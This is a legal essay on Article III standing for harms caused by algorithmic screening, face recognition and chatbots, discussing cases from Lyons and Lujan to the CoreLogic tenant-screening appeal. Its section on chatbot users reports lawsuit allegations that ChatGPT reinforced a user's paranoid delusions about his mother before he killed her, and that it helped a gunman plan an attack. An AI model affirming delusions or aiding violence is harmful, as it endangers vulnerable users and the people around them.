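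The notice is good evidence that the decision-maker used a report and that the report mattered, but it doesn't show how the software reached its result. The duty to send one applies only to reports from outside companies that count as consumer reporting agencies, so an employer that ranks résumés with its own software sends no notice. Most courts have held that people can't sue a landlord or lender merely for failing to send one. A notice may also start the time limit for suing, which can hurt a plaintiff who reads it and does nothing. Cigna made a similar argument about Rentsch. It had denied his claim in February 2018, more than five years before he sued. He said he learned about PxDx only from a news article.

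Rejected applicants don't always receive the adverse-action notice. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury from an accident, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected Mikhail because of a report from CrimSAFE, a screening program that CoreLogic sold to landlords. WinnResidential sent the notice, but the Arroyos never received it. The on-site manager told Arroyo about the rejection and gave her CoreLogic's telephone number. She didn't learn until December that the reason was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania.

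### Decisions by someone other than the defendant

Arroyo therefore knew which program the landlord had used and who had made it. But she was suing CoreLogic, although it was WinnResidential that had rejected her son. The Supreme Court has considered this kind of indirect injury mainly in suits against the government, where a third party reacts to an agency's action in a way that injures the plaintiff.

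In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor people whom hospitals had refused to treat sued the tax authorities over a rule change. Under the old rule, nonprofit hospitals that wanted the tax benefits of a charity had to treat people who couldn't pay, as far as their finances allowed. The new rule let hospitals keep those benefits while offering such patients little beyond emergency care. The Court agreed that being refused treatment was an injury, but called its connection with the tax rule speculative. The hospitals might have turned these patients away under the old rule too, and if it returned, they might give up the tax benefits to avoid the cost of free care.

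In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had standing. Federal wildlife officials had issued an opinion that protecting two species of fish required keeping more water in two reservoirs, one in Oregon and one in California. Ranchers who irrigated with the water sued those officials. The government argued that a different agency ran the reservoirs and would make the final decision. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that the defendant's act need not be the last step in causing the harm, as long as it has a "determinative or coercive effect" on someone else's action. The opinion had that effect because the agency, though technically free to ignore it, risked serious legal penalties if it did.

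A harm can be traceable to a defendant through other people's decisions even if the defendant didn't coerce them. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), states challenged a plan to ask about citizenship on the census. They feared that fewer households with noncitizens would respond, lowering the states' official populations and costing them federal money. The government objected that these households would be illegally refusing to respond because of unfounded fears. The Court found standing because such households had historically responded at lower rates, so the states were relying on a "predictable effect" rather than guesswork. The trial judge had predicted a 5.8% drop in responses from these households, and some of the states could show that they would lose money if those households were undercounted by 2%.

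In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, found that the platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the alleged pressure and had their own reasons to do so, which counted against the plaintiffs. They needed to connect a particular official's pressure with a particular platform's treatment of a particular person, and to show that it was likely to happen again. Three justices dissented, arguing that the record showed this for at least one user.

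In a hypothetical case, three landlords buy the same tenant score and reject Teresa, an applicant whose score is wrongly low. The first landlord's system automatically rejects everyone below 600, so the score determines the result, much as the wildlife opinion did in *Bennett*. The second landlord reads each file, but its rejection rate for applicants like Teresa has risen from 20% to 90% since it bought the score, which looks like a predictable effect. The third has always rejected anyone with a past eviction, and Teresa has one. She will have trouble tracing that rejection to the score, for the same reason that the users in *Murthy* had trouble tracing the platforms' decisions to the government.

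### Why the claim against CoreLogic failed

CoreLogic played a smaller role than the company that sold Teresa's score. CrimSAFE searched a database of criminal records for an applicant and reported whether it had found any of the kind the landlord wanted to know about. Arroyo argued that this violated the Fair Housing Act because it had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

After a ten-day trial, the judge ruled against Arroyo on that claim, and the Second Circuit affirmed in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). Judge Steven Menashi went through what WinnResidential had controlled. It chose which types of offense CrimSAFE should look for and how far back, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also chose the report's wording and who could see the details, which it hid from on-site staff because it worried that they would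 be thinking about their commissions. The report on Mikhail therefore showed only that CrimSAFE had found a record, with an instruction for the landlord to "verify the applicability" of it. The leasing agent didn't verify anything and told Arroyo that the answer was no.

Arroyo had to show that CoreLogic was the proximate cause of the rejection, meaning its conduct was connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold it responsible. The Fair Housing Act requires a "direct relation" between the conduct and the harm, and it is not enough that the harm was foreseeable. Menashi held that liability generally stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. CoreLogic supplied a tool, and WinnResidential then made several decisions of its own before anyone was denied an apartment.

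Other evidence makes CoreLogic look less passive. Its customers had to choose from 36 categories of offense CoreLogic had drawn up, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which supported Arroyo on this point. One category combined vandalism with certain traffic accidents, so a landlord couldn't exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in those accidents. CoreLogic advertised that CrimSAFE would "free your staff from interpreting criminal records". Before the trial, the same judge had thought such features might make CoreLogic a proximate cause. WinnResidential told a state agency that it didn't know the facts behind the criminal record findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

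Menashi answered that CrimSAFE had found Mikhail's charge only because WinnResidential had set it to look for such charges. The information was accurate, and federal law allowed CoreLogic to report it. Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which a company can be liable for a firing caused by a biased supervisor's false report, even though someone else made the decision. Menashi thought the theory didn't apply because the screening policies came from WinnResidential, not CoreLogic.

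CoreLogic won Arroyo's discrimination claim on the merits, not on standing. The Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that Article III does not require proximate cause, which is a stricter test than traceability. The panel dismissed a fair housing group's part of the case for lack of standing, but it could decide Arroyo's claim on the merits only if she had standing. Her standing makes sense under *Bennett*, since WinnResidential had acted on CoreLogic's report, though it was free not to.

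A footnote about Arroyo's other claim shows how much looser traceability is. CoreLogic had delayed giving her Mikhail's file, at first because it wanted a power of attorney that he was incapable of signing. It argued that any injury from the delay was speculative. Menashi disagreed, reasoning that with the file Arroyo could have gotten the Pennsylvania charge dropped sooner. That injury was enough for standing even though it depended on what officials in another state would have done. She lost this claim on the merits too, because she never sent a copy of her guardianship papers with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic asked for one.

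A company may be easier to hold responsible if its software does more than CrimSAFE. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools score applicants and sometimes reject them before any employer looks at them, which would leave fewer decisions between the software and the harm. The *Vargas* majority emphasized that Facebook had invented the categories, sorted users into them and built the menus that landlords used to exclude people. CoreLogic also built menus, but Arroyo lost after a trial, on findings about how one landlord had used one product, whereas the *Vargas* majority assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and was deciding whether Facebook could claim immunity for content that others had supplied.

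### When a chatbot's user kills or injures someone

The intervening decision can also be a crime. Stein-Erik Soelberg lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025, he killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). When Soelberg wrote that Adams and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT allegedly described this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt, according to Courthouse News.

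In federal court, Adams's estate could easily show injury, because her death is a concrete harm particular to her, even though she never used ChatGPT. Traceability would be harder to show, but probably not difficult at the pleading stage. *Department of Commerce* suggests that the unlawfulness of Soelberg's act would not by itself break the causal chain. The estate would need to plausibly allege that he acted predictably on what ChatGPT told him, and transcripts that name his mother would support that allegation.

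The real disputes are about duty and causation on the merits. Duty means a legal obligation to take care not to harm the plaintiff, and courts are often reluctant to make one person responsible for another's crime. Adams's estate claims that ChatGPT was a defectively designed product. On causation, OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's illness, not the chatbot, caused the deaths. But his own estate claims in a separate federal suit that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause that suit while the state case went ahead. The federal suit focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

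On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. In September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the town's secondary school during the attack sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They accused it of knowing about the plan and making a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

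OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss that month, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It argues that it doesn't have the duty of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn someone a patient has seriously threatened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarized a TechCrunch report, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These arguments are about fault and responsibility, not about whether the people in the school suffered an injury of their own.

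Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has made a similar argument about duty in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what he was planning.

The causal chain depends on the accusation. If the claim is that a chatbot gave a gunman useful advice, the chain runs from the company through the gunman to the victims. If the claim is that the company failed to warn the police, the chain also runs through the police, who would have had to take the warning seriously and find the gunman in time. A company could compare this with *Simon*, where nobody knew what the hospitals would have done. The comparison is weaker when the warning would have been specific and the authorities had a strong reason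 to act on it.

### Whether a court order would help

Redressability raises few problems when the plaintiff wants money. If CoreLogic had been liable to the Arroyos, it could have paid them whether or not any landlord changed its practices. Redressability is harder to show for an injunction, because the order would apply to the software company, but its customers make the decisions that hurt people.

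Customers who aren't part of the lawsuit can generally carry on as before. The Supreme Court relied on a similar point in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), where families challenged federal rules on the adoption of Native American children. The families had sued federal officials, but an order against those officials would not have bound the state courts and agencies that applied the rules. In *Murthy*, Barrett noted that the platforms could keep enforcing their policies even if the Court ordered federal officials to leave them alone.

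But the plaintiff doesn't have to prove exactly what the customers will do. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. The government and California doubted that carmakers would change their plans if the producers won. The producers needed to show only that they would probably sell a little more fuel. Seven justices found it likely that at least some carmakers would make more gasoline cars, and did not require statements from the carmakers to prove it.

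How the software works can make the prediction easier. If every customer uses a program that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change all their scores by removing a discriminatory factor. An order might also have required CoreLogic to stop reporting charges that had not led to convictions. Landlords like WinnResidential would then have stopped getting those charges from CrimSAFE, though they could have bought the records elsewhere. Evidence about the customers would help a judge decide how likely that was. A landlord that had kept the default settings is less likely to look for another supplier than one that had specifically asked for charges.

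What a plaintiff must show also depends on the type of injury. A job applicant who claims an equal-footing injury wants to compete without the unfair score, so he needn't show that any employer would hire him without it. He may still have to answer the objection that employers would switch to an equally unfair product.

A court order can also restrain the dangerous person. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco state court that her former boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. The judge ordered OpenAI, which had already suspended his account, to keep it blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In a federal case, the possibility that he could turn to another chatbot would weaken her argument for redressability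 but probably not defeat it, since a remedy that removes part of a danger can be enough.

A court order against the developer has the least effect when the developer no longer controls the software. If a landlord runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer may have no way to change it. A tenant who wants the landlord to stop using that model will probably have to sue the landlord.

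## How likely a future harm must be

A tenant whom a model has rejected can point to something that happened to her. People who want a court to stop a system before it hurts them must show that their injury is imminent. The Supreme Court has called imminence a "somewhat elastic concept" meant to keep out speculative claims, but it has never said how probable a harm must be. The answer often depends on whether a judge looks at one plaintiff's chance of being hurt or at the number of people who will be hurt.

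### The Los Angeles chokehold

On October 6, 1976, two Los Angeles police officers stopped Adolph Lyons, a 24-year-old Black man, because one of his taillights had burned out. One officer choked him until he blacked out, though he had not resisted. They gave him a traffic ticket and let him go. Lyons sued for damages and for an injunction to stop the police from using chokeholds on people who did not seem to be threatening deadly force.

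In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had choked, could not seek an injunction against police chokeholds. Justice Byron White accepted that the choking presumably gave Lyons standing to seek damages. But an injunction would protect him only from being choked again, and he had not shown a "real and immediate threat" of that. According to White, Lyons had to allege that he would have another encounter with the police, and also either that Los Angeles officers always choked everyone they dealt with or that the city had ordered or authorized them to do so.

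Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, noted that officers had used chokeholds at least 975 times between February 1975 and July 1980, and that 16 people had died after one since 1975. That is about 180 chokeholds a year in a city of roughly three million, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 16,500 for an average resident, though Lyons's own chance may well have been higher. Marshall objected that if the police adopted a policy of shooting one suspect in ten, no court could forbid it under the majority's rule, because nobody could show that he would be among those shot. White answered that a court could still rule on the legality of the chokehold in Lyons's suit for damages. That is true, but a city can pay damages and continue the practice.

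### "Certainly impending" or a "substantial risk"

Thirty years later, the Court considered a challenge by lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations to a 2008 law that allowed the government to secretly intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The challengers often spoke with the kind of people the government was likely to target, so they expected it to intercept their conversations too.

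In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that plaintiffs challenging a federal surveillance law lacked standing. Justice Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target their contacts, choose to do so under this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. Alito didn't put numbers on these steps, but each additional step makes the harm less likely. If each of the five had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all five would be about 33%.

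Some of the plaintiffs said they had already paid for precautions, such as traveling to meet people in person. Alito replied that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. By the same reasoning, a woman who pays a lawyer to investigate a face-matching system she fears cannot count the fee as an injury.

At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could privately tell a judge whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Justice Alito rejected this because plaintiffs have the burden of proving standing, and because a terrorist could otherwise find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit. A police department might make the same argument about a secret watchlist, but it would be less convincing about a database known to contain everyone's driver's license photo.

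In a footnote, Alito conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, though he thought the plaintiffs failed that test too. The following year, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the justices unanimously stated the two tests as alternatives. The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to accuse candidates of having supported "taxpayer-funded abortion", but an Ohio law prohibited false statements in election campaigns. The Court held that the group could sue before anyone enforced the law against it, because it planned to say things the law arguably prohibited and faced a credible threat of enforcement. FIRE, a free speech organization, explains that a panel of the state elections commission had already decided that similar statements might break the law.

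The group did not have to show that a criminal prosecution was likely. SCOTUSblog's commentary *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) points out that the Court never found a substantial risk of one. The decision is much more generous to plaintiffs than *Lyons*, partly because the group intended to make the statements that might get it into trouble, whereas White would not assume that Lyons would break a law or resist arrest. Most people who worry about an AI system are in Lyons's position. They aren't planning to do anything that would trigger it, so they have to rely on the "substantial risk" formula.

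*Standing Uncertainty*, a law review note by Sand, proposes that courts interpret that formula mathematically, using the expected value of the harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 would then count the same as a 50% chance of losing $2,000. This would help people who face a small chance of a severe harm, but it would also require judges to assign a dollar value to harms such as a night in jail.

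### Why a risk may support an injunction but not damages

Whether a risk of future harm is enough for standing depends partly on the remedy the plaintiff seeks. In *TransUnion*, the case about false terrorist alerts, Kavanaugh wrote that someone exposed to a risk may seek an injunction to prevent the harm if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. But in a suit for damages, "the mere risk of future harm, standing alone" is not a concrete injury (quoted in Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion*, 2021). He allowed a possible exception if exposure to the risk causes a separate concrete harm.

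JD Supra's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* recounts the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she can't collect damages for the danger she was in. But while he is still swerving behind her, she has good reason to want someone to stop him.

Suppose face-matching software wrongly links a woman's photo to a robbery. A detective sees the match, notices that she is a foot shorter than the robber, and discards it. She can't recover damages merely because he might have arrested her. She would do better to argue that he read a false accusation about her, since that has already happened.

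### One in 200,000

Lower courts have sometimes had numerical probabilities to consider. The best-known example is about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, which exposes people to more ultraviolet light. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed too much of it. NRDC's expert predicted more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer and more than 700 cataracts.

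The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The court's first opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, issued in March 2006, held that NRDC lacked standing. Judge Raymond Randolph divided the 10 predicted deaths by 293 million Americans and then by the 145 years the expert's model covered, which gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of such a death in any one year. He called the predicted results "minuscule".

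NRDC asked the judges to reconsider, and the EPA's own expert told them that a yearly figure was not a practical way to express this risk. In August, the D.C. Circuit withdrew its opinion and found that NRDC had standing. Randolph now used the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer, which the pesticide industry's expert put at about 1 in 200,000 and the EPA's expert put at 1 in 129,000. He inferred from these figures that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule.

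The arithmetic is right. NRDC had 490,274 members, so the industry's figure implies 2.5 cases and the EPA's implies 3.8. But the evidence had hardly changed since March. A footnote in the first opinion gave a 1 in 21 million chance of nonfatal skin cancer "over the next 145 years", but its own calculation shows that this was the chance per year. The chance over 145 years is about 1 in 146,500, which is between the two lifetime figures that Randolph accepted in August. NRDC gained standing largely because he had switched from the annual risk of death to the lifetime risk of cancer.

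Randolph expressed no opinion on whether courts should use numbers to decide standing. He also did not take a side in a disagreement among the appeals courts over whether any measurable increase in a serious risk is enough. NRDC then lost on the merits.

### Adding up small risks

A year later, the same court was much more skeptical. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, challenged a federal rule that required new cars to warn drivers about underinflated tires. The group wanted the warnings to come sooner and work with more kinds of tires, and estimated that a better rule would prevent injuries to several hundred Americans a year.

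Then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). Nobody could say which several hundred people would crash, or when, and the odds for any particular person were remote. Public Citizen could not solve this problem by combining 130,000 remote claims, because each would still be remote.

He also refused to treat the increased risk as an injury in itself. He reasoned that a risk is abstract and that everyone in the population shares it equally. If a risk counted as a present injury, every possible future harm would become a present one, and the word "imminent" would have no effect.

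Kavanaugh wrote that he would have dismissed the case if he had only the Supreme Court's decisions to follow. His own court's precedents required him to ask whether the rule substantially increased the risk to Public Citizen's members, and whether their total risk was then substantial. The answer to both had to be yes, because doubling a 1 in 100 billion risk is a large increase but still leaves a trivial risk. He added that judges should be "very strict" about what counts as substantial, and gave Public Citizen a chance to submit better evidence.

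Public Citizen's statistician estimated that one part of the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of being killed by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, which would mean between 2 and 11 deaths among 130,000 members. Even the low figure is more than twice the industry's estimate in NRDC's case, and the risk was of death rather than treatable cancer. The D.C. Circuit still ruled against the group in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008) because the judges did not trust the estimate. It included tires that had failed because of manufacturing defects and ignored the 39% of cars in which the alternative standard would have set off the warning later. The judges did not say whether the risk would have been high enough if the statistics had been sound.

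The Supreme Court addressed probability in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which environmental groups challenged a Forest Service rule that exempted small timber sales from public comment. One of their members, Jim Bensman, said that he had visited many national forests and planned to visit more. Justice Scalia noted that these forests cover more than 190 million acres, and he saw "a chance" but "hardly a likelihood" that Bensman would come across an affected site.

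Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, disagreed. He reasoned that some of the groups' members were bound to be affected, because the Forest Service admitted that it planned thousands of such projects and the groups had a great many members who used the forests. Breyer would have asked only whether the threat was realistic. He argued that a court would surely hear the case of a landowner whose neighbor builds a dam upstream, even if the damage was several years away. In the edited opinion published by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, Scalia replied that a "statistical probability" of harm to some members is not enough. The groups had to identify at least one member who had been or would be harmed.

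Breyer's dam example is somewhat different because everybody knows whose land the dam will flood. But *Summers* does make the NRDC decision look fragile, because nobody could have named the two to four members who would get cancer. A court could still uphold the result by saying that each member had her own 1 in 200,000 risk and that any one of them could have sworn to it. The court would then have to call that risk substantial without considering the risk to the other half million people, and few judges would want to do that.

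### A police face-matching system

In a hypothetical city of 500,000 adults, the police run 2,000 searches a year, each using software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with every adult's driver's license photo. The software wrongly reports a match in one out of every million comparisons between photos of different people. Officers usually notice the mistake, but one false match in 100 leads to an arrest.

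Ruth, who lives in the city, has never been in trouble. The software compares her photo with photos of suspects 2,000 times a year, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so her yearly chance of a false match is 1 in 500. Her chance of a wrongful arrest is a hundredth of that, or 1 in 50,000. Multiplying each figure by 500,000 gives the expected yearly totals for the city, which are 1,000 false matches and 10 wrongful arrests.

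| | Ruth's chance | Expected number in the city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False match within a year | 1 in 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful arrest within a year | 1 in 50,000 | 10 |
| Wrongful arrest within 50 years | About 1 in 1,000 | 500 |

Suppose Ruth asks a federal court to stop the searches. The city's lawyer can accurately say that she has a 99.998% chance of getting through the year without a wrongful arrest. Her lawyer can reply, also accurately, that the police are practically certain to arrest somebody by mistake during that year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any wrongful arrests is about 1 in 22,000.

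Ruth would probably lose. Under *Lyons*, *Public Citizen* and *Summers*, the judge must consider her own risk of harm, and her yearly risk of arrest is about a third of an average Los Angeles resident's risk of a chokehold in the 1970s. Her best precedent is the NRDC case, since her risk over 50 years is about 200 times the 1 in 200,000 that was enough for standing in that case. But courts outside Washington, D.C., don't have to follow that decision. The 50-year figure also assumes that the police will use the same software in the same way for half a century, which is very unlikely.

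She could strengthen her case by showing that her risk is above average. If the software makes 20 times as many mistakes with faces like hers, her yearly chance of a false match rises to 1 in 25, and her chance of arrest to 1 in 2,500. Police practice matters even more. If officers arrested everyone the software matched, her chance of arrest would equal her chance of a false match, and the city could expect 1,000 wrongful arrests a year instead of 10. A written policy of arresting everyone matched would also help her answer *Lyons*, because the city would have authorized the conduct she fears.

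Alternatively, Ruth could base her claim on the comparisons themselves rather than the risk of arrest. The software will certainly compare her photo with a suspect's again, perhaps tomorrow, so imminence would no longer be a problem. But she would have to persuade the judge that a comparison is a concrete harm even when it finds nothing. She could argue from the fingerprint ruling in *Bryant*, although the worker in that case had never given anyone informed consent, while Ruth gave the state her photo to get a license.

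### After the first mistake

Some people have already been through what Ruth fears. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. Face-recognition software had matched a blurry image from the store's security video to his old driver's license photo. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

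Williams clearly had standing to seek damages. An injunction would have been much harder to get if the city objected, because *Lyons* would have required him to show that the police were likely to wrongly arrest him again. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023, both after face matches. Those arrests are good evidence that the problem was not a single accident, but because each involved a different person, they are weak evidence that Williams himself would be wrongly arrested again.

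Williams's suit ended in a settlement in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted limits on its police that he might not have been able to win from a judge. Officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or put a person it identifies in a photo lineup without other evidence. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so it remains in force in December 2026.

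But a past misidentification may be better evidence of future danger than a past chokehold, because the same photo stays in the database. Suppose that 5,000 of the city's 500,000 license photos are unusually easy to confuse with other people's, and that these account for half of the 1,000 false matches each year. Each of those 5,000 people then has a 1 in 10 chance of a false match within a year, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for everyone else.

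If the software has wrongly matched Ruth once, there is about an even chance that her photo is one of the confusing ones, so her chance of another false match within a year rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 20. Her yearly chance of a wrongful arrest is still only about 1 in 2,000, and a judge following *Lyons* could easily find that she lacks standing.

Particular facts would help Ruth more than this calculation. If the software had matched her to the same burglar three times, the burglar were still at large, and the police ran his picture again whenever a house was robbed, she would have a good argument that another false match is imminent. If officers had also come to her door twice already, she would have a good argument that an arrest is a substantial risk. The city could respond by removing her photo from the database. That would protect Ruth, but it would also remove the threat that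 gave her standing to ask for an order protecting anyone else.

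## When a harm shared by many stops being one person's injury

Ruth shares her risk of a false match with every other adult in her city. That doesn't by itself defeat her case, because if the police arrest ten people by mistake, each has an injury of their own. But if Ruth complains only that the searches are illegal, without trying to show that anything will happen to her, everyone else in the city could make the same complaint. Federal courts won't hear this kind of complaint, which lawyers call a generalized grievance, because the unlawful conduct affects the plaintiff only as it affects every member of the public.

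The modern rule against generalized grievances depends on what kind of harm the plaintiff has suffered. People often mistake it for a rule about how many people share the harm, and some older opinions read that way. The most influential statement of the modern rule is in *Lujan*, the 1992 case that also set out the three elements of standing.

### Crocodiles, elephants and a consultation rule

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to consult the Interior Department, or the Commerce Department for marine species, to make sure that projects they fund won't jeopardize an endangered species. In 1978 the government applied this requirement to projects abroad, but in 1986 a new rule limited it to the United States and the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups sued to restore the earlier rule, and relied on two of their members to show an injury.

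Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt in 1986 and seen the habitat of the Nile crocodile. She said that she intended to return and hoped to see the crocodile, and that the American role in rebuilding the Aswan High Dam would harm her. In 1981, Amy Skilbred had visited the future site of a development project in Sri Lanka, partly funded by the US Agency for International Development. She had not seen an elephant or a leopard and hoped to see them on a later trip. When a lawyer asked her under oath when she would return, she mentioned the country's civil war and answered, "I don't know. Not next year, I will say. In the future" (the opinion is on Justia).

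Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that wanting to see an animal, even for purely aesthetic reasons, is a real interest. He also assumed that the projects threatened some of the species. But neither woman had made plans to return, and he held that "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent.

The groups also proposed that anyone who studies, works with or wants to see an endangered animal could sue over a threat to that species anywhere in the world. Scalia thought it "beyond all reason" that a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo could then sue because AID had not consulted the Interior Department about a project in Sri Lanka.

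### Congress's invitation to "any person"

The groups also made the argument that mattered most for later cases, based on the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue to stop a violation. The appeals court had read this provision as giving everyone a right to have agencies consult each other, and had treated the loss of that right as an injury.

Scalia rejected this argument. He agreed that people can sue over a skipped procedure if the procedure protects an interest of their own. Someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over the government's failure to study the dam's environmental effects, even if he can't show that a study would change the decision, but someone at the other end of the country can't, because the dam won't affect him.

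The Constitution requires the President to take care "that the Laws be faithfully executed". Scalia reasoned that if Congress could give every citizen a personal right to lawful administration, any citizen could ask a judge to supervise the executive branch, which would shift this responsibility from the President to the courts. Congress therefore cannot turn the public's interest in lawful government into an individual right merely by calling it one.

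Six justices joined this part of the opinion, which would not have had a majority without Anthony Kennedy and David Souter. Kennedy's separate opinion, which Souter joined, leaves Congress more room. He thought Congress can "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that create a case where none existed before, but it must at least identify the injury and connect it to the people who may sue. A provision that lets any person sue over any violation does neither. Kennedy conceded that it might seem trivial to make Kelly and Skilbred buy plane tickets, but pointed out that they did not visit the sites regularly.

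Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He thought the women's earlier trips and their careers in wildlife preservation made it likely that they would return, and that demanding definite plans was probably "an empty formality". He wrote that the same logic would require a nurse refused a job because of her race to prove that she had arranged daycare for her child.

Blackmun also thought Scalia had misidentified whose power was at stake. Congress could have prohibited any project that would destroy more than 5% of a species. Instead it chose a more flexible method, requiring agencies to consult before they act. If nobody can enforce that duty in court, he argued, the executive branch gains power at the expense of Congress, not of the courts.

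Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with Blackmun that the women had standing, but he voted against the groups because he didn't think the consultation requirement applied abroad.

Blackmun's objection to requiring plane tickets is a good one. A tourist with a reservation for March would have had a much stronger claim to standing than a wildlife professional who sincerely meant to return, although the crocodiles may matter more to the professional. But the requirement separates people who will encounter the damage from people who only care about it, which a test of sincerity alone can't do.

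### From taxpayers to voters

The rule against generalized grievances is much older than *Lujan*. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), a taxpayer, Harriet Frothingham, challenged a law that gave states money to reduce deaths among mothers and infants, saying it would increase her taxes. The Court dismissed her suit because she shared her interest in the Treasury's money with millions of others and the effect on her taxes was tiny and impossible to determine. It held that a plaintiff needs a direct injury of his own, and that suffering "in some indefinite way in common with people generally" is not enough.

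That reasoning combined two objections, that millions of people were in Frothingham's position and that her loss was too indefinite to count. Later courts have had to work out which objection mattered.

In 1974 the Court dismissed two more suits on the same day. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War*, opponents of the Vietnam War argued that members of Congress could not also be officers in the military reserves, because the Constitution forbids them to hold another federal office. In *United States v. Richardson*, a taxpayer wanted the government to publish the Central Intelligence Agency's spending. He cited the Constitution's requirement of a regular public account of federal money and said he couldn't cast an informed vote without one. The Court held that both complaints were shared by the public at large.

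In *Lance v. Coffman* (2007), four Colorado voters sued after their state's supreme court kept a congressional district map adopted by a judge and blocked the legislature's replacement. The voters argued that the Constitution gives the job of drawing districts to state legislatures. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case in a short unsigned opinion because the only injury they alleged was that the state had not followed the law.

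For much of this period it was unclear whether the bar on generalized grievances came from the Constitution or from judicial caution. In *Warth v. Seldin* (1975), the Court listed it among the "prudential" limits that judges place on themselves and Congress can remove. *Lujan* suggested that it came from the Constitution. In a footnote to the unanimous opinion in *Lexmark* (2014), Scalia wrote that the bar rests on Article III, though he acknowledged that the Court had sometimes justified it on prudential grounds. The remark wasn't necessary to decide the case, but the Court has since treated the bar as part of the constitutional test for injury, which means Congress cannot lift it.

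### When everybody is hurt

In other cases, the Court has let people sue over harms that they shared with an enormous number of others.

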